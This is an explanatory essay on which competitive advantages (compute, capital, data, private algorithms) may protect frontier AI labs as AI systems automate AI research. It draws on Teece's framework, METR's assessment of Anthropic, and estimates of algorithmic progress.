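# What Will Protect AI Labs' Advantages Once AI Automates Algorithmic Research

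## What is an AI lab's advantage made of?

Frontier AI labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train general-purpose AI models at or near the best existing capability. They compete to sell access to their models, and each tries to hold something the others lack: better training methods, more chips, more money, exclusive data, or products that customers are reluctant to leave. Such an advantage is called a moat if rivals cannot cheaply copy or buy it and it therefore protects a profit or a lead.

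Until recently, people did nearly all the research behind better training methods. AI systems now do a growing share of it. If they come to do most of it, some of these advantages may become more valuable and others less.

### From idea to product

Making a model starts with research. A researcher, or an AI system doing a researcher's work, proposes a change to the recipe, such as a different network design or a new way of rewarding correct answers. People in the field loosely call the whole recipe an "algorithm". This research mainly requires skilled labour, and it produces only a guess about what will improve the model.

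The lab tests the guess by training small models with and without the change. It then repeats the comparison at larger sizes, because a trick that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one. These tests use experiment compute, meaning computing capacity for testing ideas. The lab also gathers and cleans training data, and uses additional compute to generate synthetic data, which is text that a model writes for another model to learn from.

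The final training run then produces the model that the lab releases. In pre-training, the network learns to predict the next word or word fragment in a text, using trillions of them. In post-training, it learns from examples of good answers and from reinforcement learning, where it attempts tasks and the training process strengthens the behavior that earned a reward. The final run needs the recipe, the data and a large block of chips at once.

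After release, the lab serves the model, and every answer uses some inference compute, the capacity that runs a trained model. The product comes last, and it can be a chat application, a coding tool, or an interface through which other companies' software calls the model. Its inputs are those of any software firm, such as engineers, a sales force, a brand, and a place in the tools customers already use.

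*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that final runs made up 9.6% of the roughly $5 billion OpenAI spent on research and development (R&D) compute in 2024. The figures were 22.6% of $141 million for MiniMax and 12.3% of $216 million for Z.ai, both much smaller Chinese companies. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models that were never released. Final runs probably account for a somewhat larger share of the operations performed than of the spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often.

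A lab's research budget mostly buys knowledge of what works, so a follower who picks up that knowledge could skip much of the search. If so, a company behind the frontier should be able to put a larger share of its budget into final training runs. Denain and Wu checked their data for this pattern. MiniMax fits it, but Z.ai does not clearly fit. The test is largely inconclusive because it covers only three companies and the error bars are wide.

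Serving customers takes much of the remaining compute. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing capacity, puts OpenAI's 2025 split at roughly half for R&D and half for inference. Anthropic devotes a larger share to R&D. Its compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, and less than a third of that went to serving customers, according to Downing's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023.

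A finished model stays valuable for only a short time. *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026), which analyzes the company's IPO prospectus, reports that models six months old or less bring in more than 80% of Anthropic's current revenue. OpenAI's GPT-5 lasted four months, which Epoch AI thinks was too short for its gross profit to cover even the R&D spending of the four months before launch. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) notes that Anthropic has long commitments to cloud providers, while its customers can leave at any time. A lab that stopped improving its models would probably lose most of its income quite soon, so the source of its next improvement matters more than the model it has now.

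### Algorithmic efficiency and effective compute

A lab can improve a model with a better recipe or with more chips, and researchers compare the two by converting one into the other. Fix a level of capability, for example a certain accuracy at predicting text, and ask how much training compute a recipe needs to reach it. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of that amount: a recipe that gets there on half the operations is twice as efficient. Effective compute combines both inputs:

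effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

Suppose lab A trains a model with 10^26 operations, using a reference recipe whose efficiency counts as 1. Lab B has half the compute, 5 × 10^25 operations, but its recipe is twice as efficient. B's effective compute is 5 × 10^25 × 2 = 10^26, the same as A's, so on this measure the two models should be equally capable. OpenAI has made a similar trade. It had raised training compute about a hundredfold with each numbered generation of GPT, but Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, the model before it.

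*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that algorithmic progress halved the compute needed for a fixed level of performance roughly every eight months. At that rate, a lab whose recipes are eight months out of date could catch up by training with twice the compute, and a lab sixteen months behind would need four times as much.

The conversion is less exact than the formula suggests, because the same improvement can be worth different amounts at different scales. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares an earlier estimate of a 22,000-fold gain over ten years with experiments on small models. At around 10^15 operations, all the tested innovations together gave about an 8-fold gain. At 10^16, the gain could be around 20-fold, less than the 32-fold hardware improvement that Moore's law would have brought in a decade. Much of the large-scale gain came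 from replacing the LSTM, an older kind of network, with the transformer, the design behind today's language models. On a logarithmic scale, that change accounts for 72% of the measured gain at 2023 levels of compute, and a better balance between model size and amount of data accounts for most of the rest.

This makes it harder to divide a lab's lead into an algorithm part and a compute part. A good idea may be worth more to the lab with more chips, and a rival that copies the idea without the chips may get only some of the benefit.

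### Who profits from an invention

A better recipe may earn its inventor nothing. In *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revised version of a 1986 article, the economist David Teece tries to explain why inventors so often fail to profit from their inventions. The British firm EMI introduced the CAT scanner in the United States in 1973, lost its lead within six years and had left the business by the eighth. Royal Crown introduced the first diet cola, but Coca-Cola and Pepsi followed almost immediately and took away the benefit of being first. IBM, by contrast, succeeded with its 1981 personal computer even though neither the design nor the parts were advanced, and it had shipped more than 500,000 by the end of 1984.

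Teece explains these outcomes partly by how hard the invention is to copy, which he calls the regime of appropriability. The regime is tight if the law or the nature of the technology keeps imitators out, as with the formula for Coca-Cola syrup, and loose if almost nothing does. His example of a loose regime is an algorithm, the simplex method for optimisation problems. Patents give limited protection, since competitors can often invent around them at modest cost. Tacit knowledge, the know-how that nobody has written down, protects better because others usually have to be shown it by someone who has it.

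The other part of the explanation is complementary assets, which are whatever a firm needs besides the invention to sell it, such as factories, distribution or after-sales service. Some are generic, like the equipment for making running shoes, which any firm can buy. Others are specialized, and a newcomer cannot simply order them. Mazda's rotary engine, for example, needed its own repair facilities, which were of little use without the engine.

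An inventor whose invention is hard to copy profits even without complementary assets, because protection gives the inventor time to build them or license the invention to someone who has them. If the invention is easy to copy, the profit goes to whoever controls the specialized assets. Teece adds that complementary assets matter little while an industry is still competing over basic designs. Once one design has won, competition moves to price and volume, and access to the assets becomes critical.

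### "We have no moat"

A leaked Google document started the public argument over which kind of industry AI is. Patel and Ahmad (2023) published it on 4 May 2023 in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, noting that they disagreed with it. Fortune (2023) named its writer as Luke Sernau, a senior engineer, who had circulated it inside the company in early April.

Sernau was reacting to what happened with LLaMA, a language model that Meta launched in February 2023 without publishing its weights, the trained parameters needed to run or alter it. Within a week the weights were on the internet. Hobbyists and university groups then improved the model quickly, helped by low-rank adaptation, which trains a small add-on instead of the whole network. One group built a chatbot called Vicuna for $300. Another built one called Koala for $100, and in more than half of comparisons people either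 preferred it to ChatGPT or had no preference. Sernau concluded that neither Google nor OpenAI had any secret it could keep, especially because researchers kept leaving for competitors and taking their knowledge with them. He thought nobody would pay for a restricted model if a free one was about as good. Willison (2023), in *Leaked Google document*, called Sernau's document the most interesting piece he had read on language models in a while.

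Sernau's evidence did not fully support his conclusion. He called the evaluation of Vicuna suspect, and most of his examples started from weights that Meta had paid to train, so they showed that altering a strong model was cheap but gave little indication of what it cost to make one. Customers have not spent their money as he expected, either. Open models, which anyone can download and run, now do about a third of the world's AI work but collect about 4% of the revenue, according to figures from Mozilla, a maker of open-source software, that Tech Policy Press published. Part of that gap is probably due to price, since many companies can offer the same open model and undercut one another. Even so, many customers still pay for closed models.

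### Old moats

In their 2024 working paper *Old Moats for New Models*, Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj applied Teece's framework to the same industry. Like Sernau, they doubted that secrets would protect a lab's advantage, but they expected a few large firms to dominate.

According to the paper, patents do little to protect labs from copying. Google's researchers described the transformer in a public paper in 2017, and much AI research is too abstract to patent anyway. Secrecy offers more protection. Labs can withhold weights, training data and methods, and much of the work depends on craft that textbooks seldom teach, such as a feel for which settings to try. The paper gives mixed answers on how far this protection goes. It first concludes, tentatively, that secrecy and tacit knowledge make pioneers hard to copy. It then treats the LLaMA leak as a natural experiment in which secrecy failed,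 and argues overall that neither patents nor secrecy will keep entrants out for long. Automated research could strengthen or weaken this protection, because craft once held in researchers' heads would be stored in an AI system's weights and records, which are easier to secure than a person's knowledge but also easier to copy in full.

Azoulay and colleagues place the lasting advantage in six complementary assets:

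- the compute environment for training
- the capacity to serve models to customers
- safety and governance procedures
- benchmarks for measuring models
- training data that is not public
- data network effects, where use of a model generates data that improves it

They illustrate the first with Meta's plan to install 350,000 Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2024, worth around $10 billion at retail prices. Meta could give away the weights of every model it trained and still control the machines that train the next one. They also found that by the end of 2023 about 30% of the language models from startups and academic groups descended from LLaMA, yet the closed models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google kept spreading. They expect newcomers to build applications on top of a few firms' models, much as developers build for smartphone app stores. They acknowledge that the decisive asset may be one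 nobody has identified yet.

The six items do not look equally strong. Many benchmarks are public, and safety procedures keep rivals out mainly if regulators or customers insist on them. Compute matters most, but it does not fit neatly into Teece's categories. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. A chip that any lab can rent is closer to a generic asset, which should give no lab a lasting edge. But generic assets can still run short, and then the gain goes to whoever owns them or reserved them early. If a lab rents its chips, that may be its cloud provider. Anthropic seems to be moving away from this position. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company also plans to set up its own data centers.

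### What automation might change

Sernau and Azoulay et al. wrote about research that people do. If AI systems instead propose, run and interpret the experiments, with little or no human work, algorithms may become easy to find or copy. The complementary assets that might then stay scarce are compute, the capital that pays for it, proprietary data, and products that keep their customers.

Secrecy can help protect a method that is easy to copy but hard to discover. A rival still has to learn it from a leak, a publication, a departing employee or the leader's product, and the leader can try to close those routes. Secrecy doesn't help if the method is easy to discover, because rivals' own systems will arrive at it independently.

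Automation could instead make private algorithms a stronger advantage. The best automated researcher is itself a product of private algorithms, and a lab might keep it for internal use and have it find the next improvements before anyone else has a comparable system. If fewer staff held the knowledge, less of it would leak when they changed jobs. The leader could then make discoveries much more easily than its rivals. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as making "closing the loop", that is, having AI improve AI, Anthropic's core business plan, and reports the company's claim that it will lose to its rivals if it does not manage this. That claim is consistent with automation giving one lab a decisive private advantage, but equally consistent with every surviving lab closing the loop and none gaining on the others. Which of these happens depends largely on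 whether the leader's systems find improvements faster than rivals can obtain or rediscover them.

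## How much AI research do AI systems do now?

AI systems already do much of the work of AI research, but people still make most of the decisions about what to study and which results to build on. Writing code is the most automated part. AI systems also run many experiments that a person has specified, though they often need help. So neither OpenAI nor Anthropic, the two labs whose figures follow, has yet automated research to the point where it needs little or no human work.

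### Code, experiments and choices

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026, the company's engineers each contributed about eight times as many lines of code per day as they once had, mostly by directing and reviewing what its model Claude wrote. It adds that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because counting lines doesn't measure their quality.

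Even if every new line were as useful as an old one, research would not go eight times as fast, because coding is only part of the job. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, worked out in July what the eightfold increase would imply under a simple economic model:

researcher speed-up = M^β

Here M is the factor by which code output rises, and β is the share of working time that researchers spent coding before AI. With M = 8 and β = 0.5, the speed-up is the square root of 8, or about 2.8. If AI speeds up low-stakes code more than high-stakes code, the speed-up falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. The true figure could be higher, since the calculation assumes that AI helps only with code, or lower if AI writes longer programs to do the same thing.

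When code takes less time to write, more experiments are worth trying. One Anthropic researcher told METR that coding one idea used to take a day or two, so staff left some experiments undone, and that with AI's help they now test far more ideas. At OpenAI, the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, but the company also had much more compute than in 2025, which would have allowed more experiments anyway.

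Anthropic says Claude is much worse at choosing goals than at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but the gap may be closing. The company tested whether Claude could pick a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the human's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Picking the next step in a project someone else started is still easier than deciding which projects a lab should fund.

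People outside the labs seem to divide the work similarly. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding tool. In a typical session, the person made most decisions about what to do, and Claude made most decisions about how to do it.

### OpenAI's "research intern"

OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that it had met its year-old goal of having an automated research intern. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

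According to OpenAI's usage figures, its research staff quickly took up AI agents, which are models that use tools to work through a task in many steps. Until June 2026, agents ran for fewer total hours than the staff worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. The median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. "Researcher" here includes managers and people who build infrastructure.

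Agents may do more or less than three quarters of OpenAI's research, because an hour of agent time may produce much more or much less than an hour of a person's time, and some agent time goes into failed attempts. Agents also need supervision. When they successfully completed tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, they needed at least one human intervention more than half the time.

OpenAI also sorted the agents' output by research phase. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January, and by August technical help and monitoring training runs had also grown. High-level planning remained a minimal share. That share may slightly understate the agents' influence, since a decision takes fewer words to write down than a program. Still, it fits OpenAI's statement that people set priorities and judge which results to pursue.

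Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours to help researchers fix their experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team ended its office hours. Posts in one of the main internal help channels also declined. This is decent evidence that agents have removed a real source of delay, but it doesn't show how much faster the models improved.

### Anthropic's 26%

Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Campbell (2026) reported the estimate in September in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*.

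AI systems that lead a piece of work, as the term is used here, are still supervised by humans. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, which might share the blind spots of the system they rate or give too much credit to work that only looks independent. If the method stayed the same, the rise from February is probably more informative than the level, because a constant bias would affect both months. Even perfect ratings would measure only a share of the work, and a lab's progress may depend mostly on a few decisions that take little time.

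Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the company report this estimate, how well people oversee the actions of its AI agents, and how it allocates compute. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access to internal data so that they can check such figures. Two further measures would help show whether AI is replacing researchers or only assisting them: how researchers divide their time, and how much of a lab's research budget goes to machines instead of salaries.

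### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most thorough outside check so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR asked whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any change was due to AI.

METR's staff, equal to about two and a half full-time people, worked on the question for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed Anthropic's internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI usage, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic gave them scores for unreleased models, but they neither requested nor received access to those models. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyze the data.

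Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They said 1.3 times or 3 times the old rate would not have surprised them.

The published evidence is mainly Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. In METR's main analysis, the score had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times its earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). If that is right, Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the old pace.

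That interval understates the real uncertainty because it covers only the error in each model's score, as Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Different assumptions about how the difficulty of test questions is distributed give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

The estimate also drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests that the scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later growth, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Whether the acceleration is confined to one lab matters for competition, because it would then widen that lab's lead, while an acceleration shared by all labs might not.

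Unreleased models strengthen the case that something lasting changed. From public models alone, one could argue that Anthropic made a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise kept to its old pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the internal models rule this out, and notes that recent additions raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that improves AI.)

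METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, while other factors probably played a large role in late 2025. One researcher said hiring was probably the biggest cause, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on AI's share. On a simple reading, if the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old rate. At the low end of METR's range, where the pace is 1.3 times the old rate, the same share would raise it to only about 1.24 times.

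Most of this effect comes from AI assisting researchers. According to Globaia's summary, METR found that AI could not yet make major advances on its own in the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life".

### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers, which suggests that it considers at least some of its methods worth keeping secret. METR could say where a redaction mattered to a conclusion, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

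The redacted parts include METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks and its reasons for attributing most of the current speed-up to AI. Both are central to judging whether the speed-up will continue. METR acknowledged that readers have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that the redactions made the work harder to check, and said many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

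Anthropic's public and private statements have also differed somewhat. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same document, it put its central estimate just below two and said the true figure might be higher. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

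The factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses it as a threshold. Anthropic will count progress as "dramatically accelerated" if the overall pace is, or looks set to become, twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and automation is a plausible cause. The company states in its IPO filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has already met it. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

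Cotra's reading is plausible but not certain. The policy compares today's pace with the fastest earlier pace, but METR compared today's pace with a period that may have included a relatively slow stretch for Anthropic. Separately, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

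### How far to trust the numbers

Researchers report much larger speed-ups than the benchmarks show. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff used emoji reactions to estimate how much the best internal model sped up their work, and the average was about 12 times. METR treated this as very loose evidence. The figure could be consistent with a doubling of the overall pace of progress, because faster researchers still have to wait for experiments and training runs. Cotra estimates that such a doubling might require researchers to work around 10 times faster.

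More formal surveys have had problems too. METR (2026) reviewed a survey in Anthropic's February risk report and found that it provided little evidence about the level of risk because of its sample size and the coarseness and framing of its questions. Anthropic staff had reported a fourfold gain in productivity from Mythos, but Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* questions whether they meant it literally and recommends that a third party run the surveys and interviews.

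Controlled trials would avoid some of these problems, but they are getting harder to run. METR has tried to measure how much AI speeds up software developers by comparing tasks done with and without it. In a February update on those trials (METR 2026), 30% to 50% of developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. The trials therefore missed tasks where AI would have helped most, and probably underestimated its effect. Self-reports may well overestimate it.

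Benchmarks are limited in a different way, because most test tasks with clear answers. Epoch AI looked for acceleration in four measures of AI capability and found it in three, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the result. The fourth, a coding test that allowed only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, though it had too little early data to rule it out.

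Strong benchmark scores do not guarantee good work on ordinary assignments. In November 2026 Epoch AI tried six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own work. None met its standard for employees, not even the two that scored highest on its capabilities index, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

### Will full automation follow?

In January 2026 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, published the findings of an expert workshop on automating AI research. The participants disagreed about whether partial automation would lead to full automation. They also started from different assumptions about how AI research works, which makes the disagreement hard to settle with new data.

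The evidence from later in 2026 can support both views. Someone who expects full automation can extrapolate the trends. Mowshowitz quotes a projection by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and plausibly comes close to full automation by the end of that year. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Recent forecasts have also been too low. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

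The opposing argument is that AI has taken over the easiest tasks first. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the main bottlenecks. It also says compute may limit progress more as other obstacles disappear. On this view, going from 26% of the work to 90% could be much harder than going from 1% to 26%, so extrapolating the early figures in a straight line would overestimate future automation.

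The rise in Claude's score at picking the next research step counts somewhat against this view, because it shows progress on judgment as well as execution. But this result comes from one company's internal test over five months. OpenAI's schedule is also slower than Todd's projection. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and expects even that system to work under human supervision.

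## How much of today's lead comes from private algorithms?

Automated research affects competition between labs mainly through the algorithms it produces, so it matters how much of today's lead comes from algorithms that rivals lack. Compute seems to explain most of the gap between the frontier labs and everyone else. The frontier labs have much more similar compute budgets, so a private method that helped as much as doubling or tripling compute could decide which of them leads. The public data are too poor to show whether any lab has such a method.

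### Compute, shared progress and "secret sauce"

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate these causes. They gathered 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with each model's training compute and its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test. They then fitted one equation to all of them:

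log-odds of score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(training compute) + period effect + developer effect + model effect

If p is the score corrected for lucky guesses, the log-odds are ln(p / (1 − p)). They are zero at 50% and keep rising as p approaches 100%.

The period effect is the same for every model released in the same period and captures progress that all developers share. The developer effect is the same for every model from one company, and Mertens and colleagues call it the company's "secret sauce". They estimate a separate effect for each of ten major developers and group the others by size. The model effect is whatever remains.

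An effect of x is equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(x/0.79). The effect for the last period, from mid-2024 to March 2025, is 0.69, and 10^(0.69/0.79) is about 7.5. So reaching a given score took about 7.5 times as much compute in early 2023 as in late 2024.

Developers differ by up to a factor of 61 in how efficiently their models turn compute into test performance. Models from the same developer also differ widely. After allowing for release date, a model at the 90th percentile is 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th.

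The 61-fold figure compares Microsoft and Nvidia with a group of small developers, so it is of little use for comparing frontier developers with one another. The published coefficients imply that Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI are roughly 6 to 13 times as efficient as the small developers, which puts the four within a factor of about two of one another. These estimates are imprecise, because the standard errors for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are nearly as large as the effects. In a separate regression on 61 large models from major developers, the most efficient of the four companies is between six and seven times as efficient as the least, though this estimate is also imprecise.

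### What ten times the compute buys

Suppose a lab's model scores 50%, so its log-odds are zero. A rival with the same methods and ten times the compute would have log-odds of 0.79 and score 1 / (1 + e^−0.79), or about 69%.

Another rival has the same compute as the first lab, but its private methods are three times as efficient, which is like having three times the compute. Since log₁₀(3) is about 0.48, the gain is 0.79 × 0.48 = 0.38, and the score is about 59%. This rival would need methods ten times as efficient as the first lab's to match the one with more chips.

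Both advantages add fewer points near the top of the scale. A model that scores 90% would rise to about 95% with ten times the compute, or about 93% with three times the efficiency. The coefficient is also smaller, 0.47, for large models from major developers. With that value, the two rivals in the first example would score about 61% and 56%. A frontier lab may therefore gain less from either advantage than the main estimate suggests.

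### What moved the frontier

Mertens and colleagues used the equation to explain how the best score in their data rose from 30.2% (Meta's Llama 2 70B) to 84.6% (OpenAI's GPT-4.5). By their figures, GPT-4.5 took about 5,000 times as much compute. They also used it to explain a 50-fold fall in the compute needed for the smallest models from major developers that scored at least 15%. The table gives the contributions in log-odds.

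| Source of the change | Best models | Smallest models reaching 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |

At the frontier, compute accounts for more than the whole rise in scores, because GPT-4.5 scored worse than its compute, release date and developer would predict. The difference between OpenAI's and Meta's developer effects was equivalent to only about 2.2 times as much compute. Compute made up 77% of the earlier model's explained performance and 88% of the later model's. Mertens and colleagues summarize this range as 80% to 90%.

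That percentage explains why a frontier model beats a small or old one, but not why two frontier models with similar compute differ. If two labs had exactly the same amount of compute, the whole gap between them, however small, would have to come from differences in method, data and luck.

Private methods matter more below the frontier. For the small models, they contributed about as much as shared progress. A company with such methods may not have a better model than its rivals, but it can offer the same quality more cheaply. That could protect its profit margin even if the methods add little to its lead in capability.

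### Why the same idea is worth more to a larger lab

In the equation, a better algorithm multiplies everyone's compute by the same number. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives reasons to doubt this assumption.

On a plot with logarithmic axes, a model's prediction error falls roughly in a straight line as training compute grows. Some algorithmic improvements shift the line sideways, which saves the same fraction of compute at every scale. Others make the line steeper, so the fraction saved grows with the size of the training run.

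The researchers trained LSTMs and transformers at several small sizes to see whether the transformer's advantage grows with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high error level, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extrapolating to the large training runs of 2023, they estimated that an LSTM would need about 352 times as much compute as an early transformer. Later changes to the transformer, such as better ways of encoding word order, hardly affected how quickly error falls as compute increases, and most of them reduced the compute needed by less than half.

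Another change with this property was to the balance between model size and training data. Researchers first recommended spending extra compute mainly on larger models, but later found that data should grow just as fast as model size. The earlier advice wasted little compute in small runs but more in large ones. Correcting it improved compute efficiency about 3.7-fold at 2023 scale, assuming labs had followed the earlier advice.

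Suppose the efficiency gain from a new idea doubles with each tenfold increase in compute. Lab A trains with 10^26 operations, and the idea makes its training four times as efficient. Lab B trains with 10^25 operations, and the idea makes its training only twice as efficient. Lab A's effective compute was 10 times Lab B's before the idea and is 20 times Lab B's after it, even though both labs use it.

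Researchers published both the transformer and the corrected balance between model size and training data, so the labs with the most compute didn't need secrecy to gain the most from them. A large lab is also more likely to find such ideas, because they may look unimpressive until someone tests them at scale, which takes a lot of experiment compute.

Private tricks may also be worth less together than their individual test results suggest. The researchers multiplied the gains from each change they had tested and got 21.7-fold, but they measured only 7.9-fold when they combined the changes in one model. Some of the changes apparently solve the same problems, so a rival that lacks one of them may lose little if it has the others.

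The evidence for scale-dependence is suggestive but thin. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude of compute. *Algorithmic progress in language models* found that changes in slope contributed almost nothing. Mertens and colleagues found no statistically significant change in slope over their sample, but their data begin five years after the transformer, so they could have missed the largest such change. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which compares models across many tests, assumes in its main estimate that algorithmic gains are the same at every scale.

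### How fast algorithms improve

The value of a six-month lead in a lab's methods depends on how much methods improve in that time. Researchers have measured the yearly rate of improvement in quite different ways.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Dwarkesh Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using public recipes and datasets from 2019 to 2025. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses an estimate of how quickly the inference compute needed for a fixed score on a science test has fallen. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), tracks the least training compute that any model has needed to reach a given capability.

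| What the estimate covers | Efficiency gain per year | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Small models, public recipes and data, 2019–2025 | 1.6× | Patel and Han |
| Main known innovations, extrapolated to large runs, 2012–2023 | 2.1× | *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* |
| Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3× | *Algorithmic progress in language models* |
| Inference compute for a fixed science score | 3.2× | Tadepalli |
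| All training, including post-training | 10× (2× to 50×) | Epoch AI |
| Least training compute for a given capability, 2023–2025 | 16× to 60× | MIRI |

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that the rate of algorithmic progress was about 4x a year, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

If algorithms improve threefold a year, a six-month lead is equivalent to having about 1.7 times as much compute. In the earlier example, that would raise a score of 50% to about 55%. If they improve tenfold a year, the same lead is equivalent to 3.2 times as much compute and would raise the score to about 60%. To offset a rival's tenfold advantage in compute, a lab would need a lead of about two years at the slower rate or one year at the faster rate.

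The estimates disagree partly because they count different things. The highest ones include post-training, and they may include small models trained on the outputs of larger ones, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with only 3% of its training compute. Distillation looks extremely efficient if a researcher counts only the smaller model's compute, but the larger model has to be trained first. Distillation therefore helps a follower catch up more than it helps a leader move ahead.

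Estimates of algorithmic progress also depend on the baseline. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* considers a series of ever-larger transformers that use a mixture of experts, a design that runs only part of the network at a time. Their efficiency relative to LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, but they remain about twice as efficient as ordinary transformers throughout. A frontier lab's rivals already have transformers, so only the comparison with ordinary transformers is relevant to its lead.

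Differences in labs' private algorithms can also bias the threefold estimate. Epoch AI's Anson Ho, who worked on it, now says that it implicitly assumed all labs had equally good software at any given time. Whitfill's *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025) shows that the estimate is too low if labs with better algorithms also tend to use more compute, and too high if they tend to use less. Ho calls the criticism potentially devastating because the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower.

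Better data would have to come from the labs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists the growth of algorithmic efficiency inside labs among the biggest unknowns, and notes that public estimates of training compute for models since 2024 are uncertain.

### What the developer effect contains

Even a precise estimate of the developer effect would include more than algorithms. Mertens and colleagues define "secret sauce" to include high-quality datasets, stronger models used as teachers, and good engineering. Microsoft's high efficiency may owe much to data. Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argues that better data explains most of what people call algorithmic progress, and Epoch AI notes that Millidge's examples include Microsoft's Phi models, which are small and rely on synthetic data.

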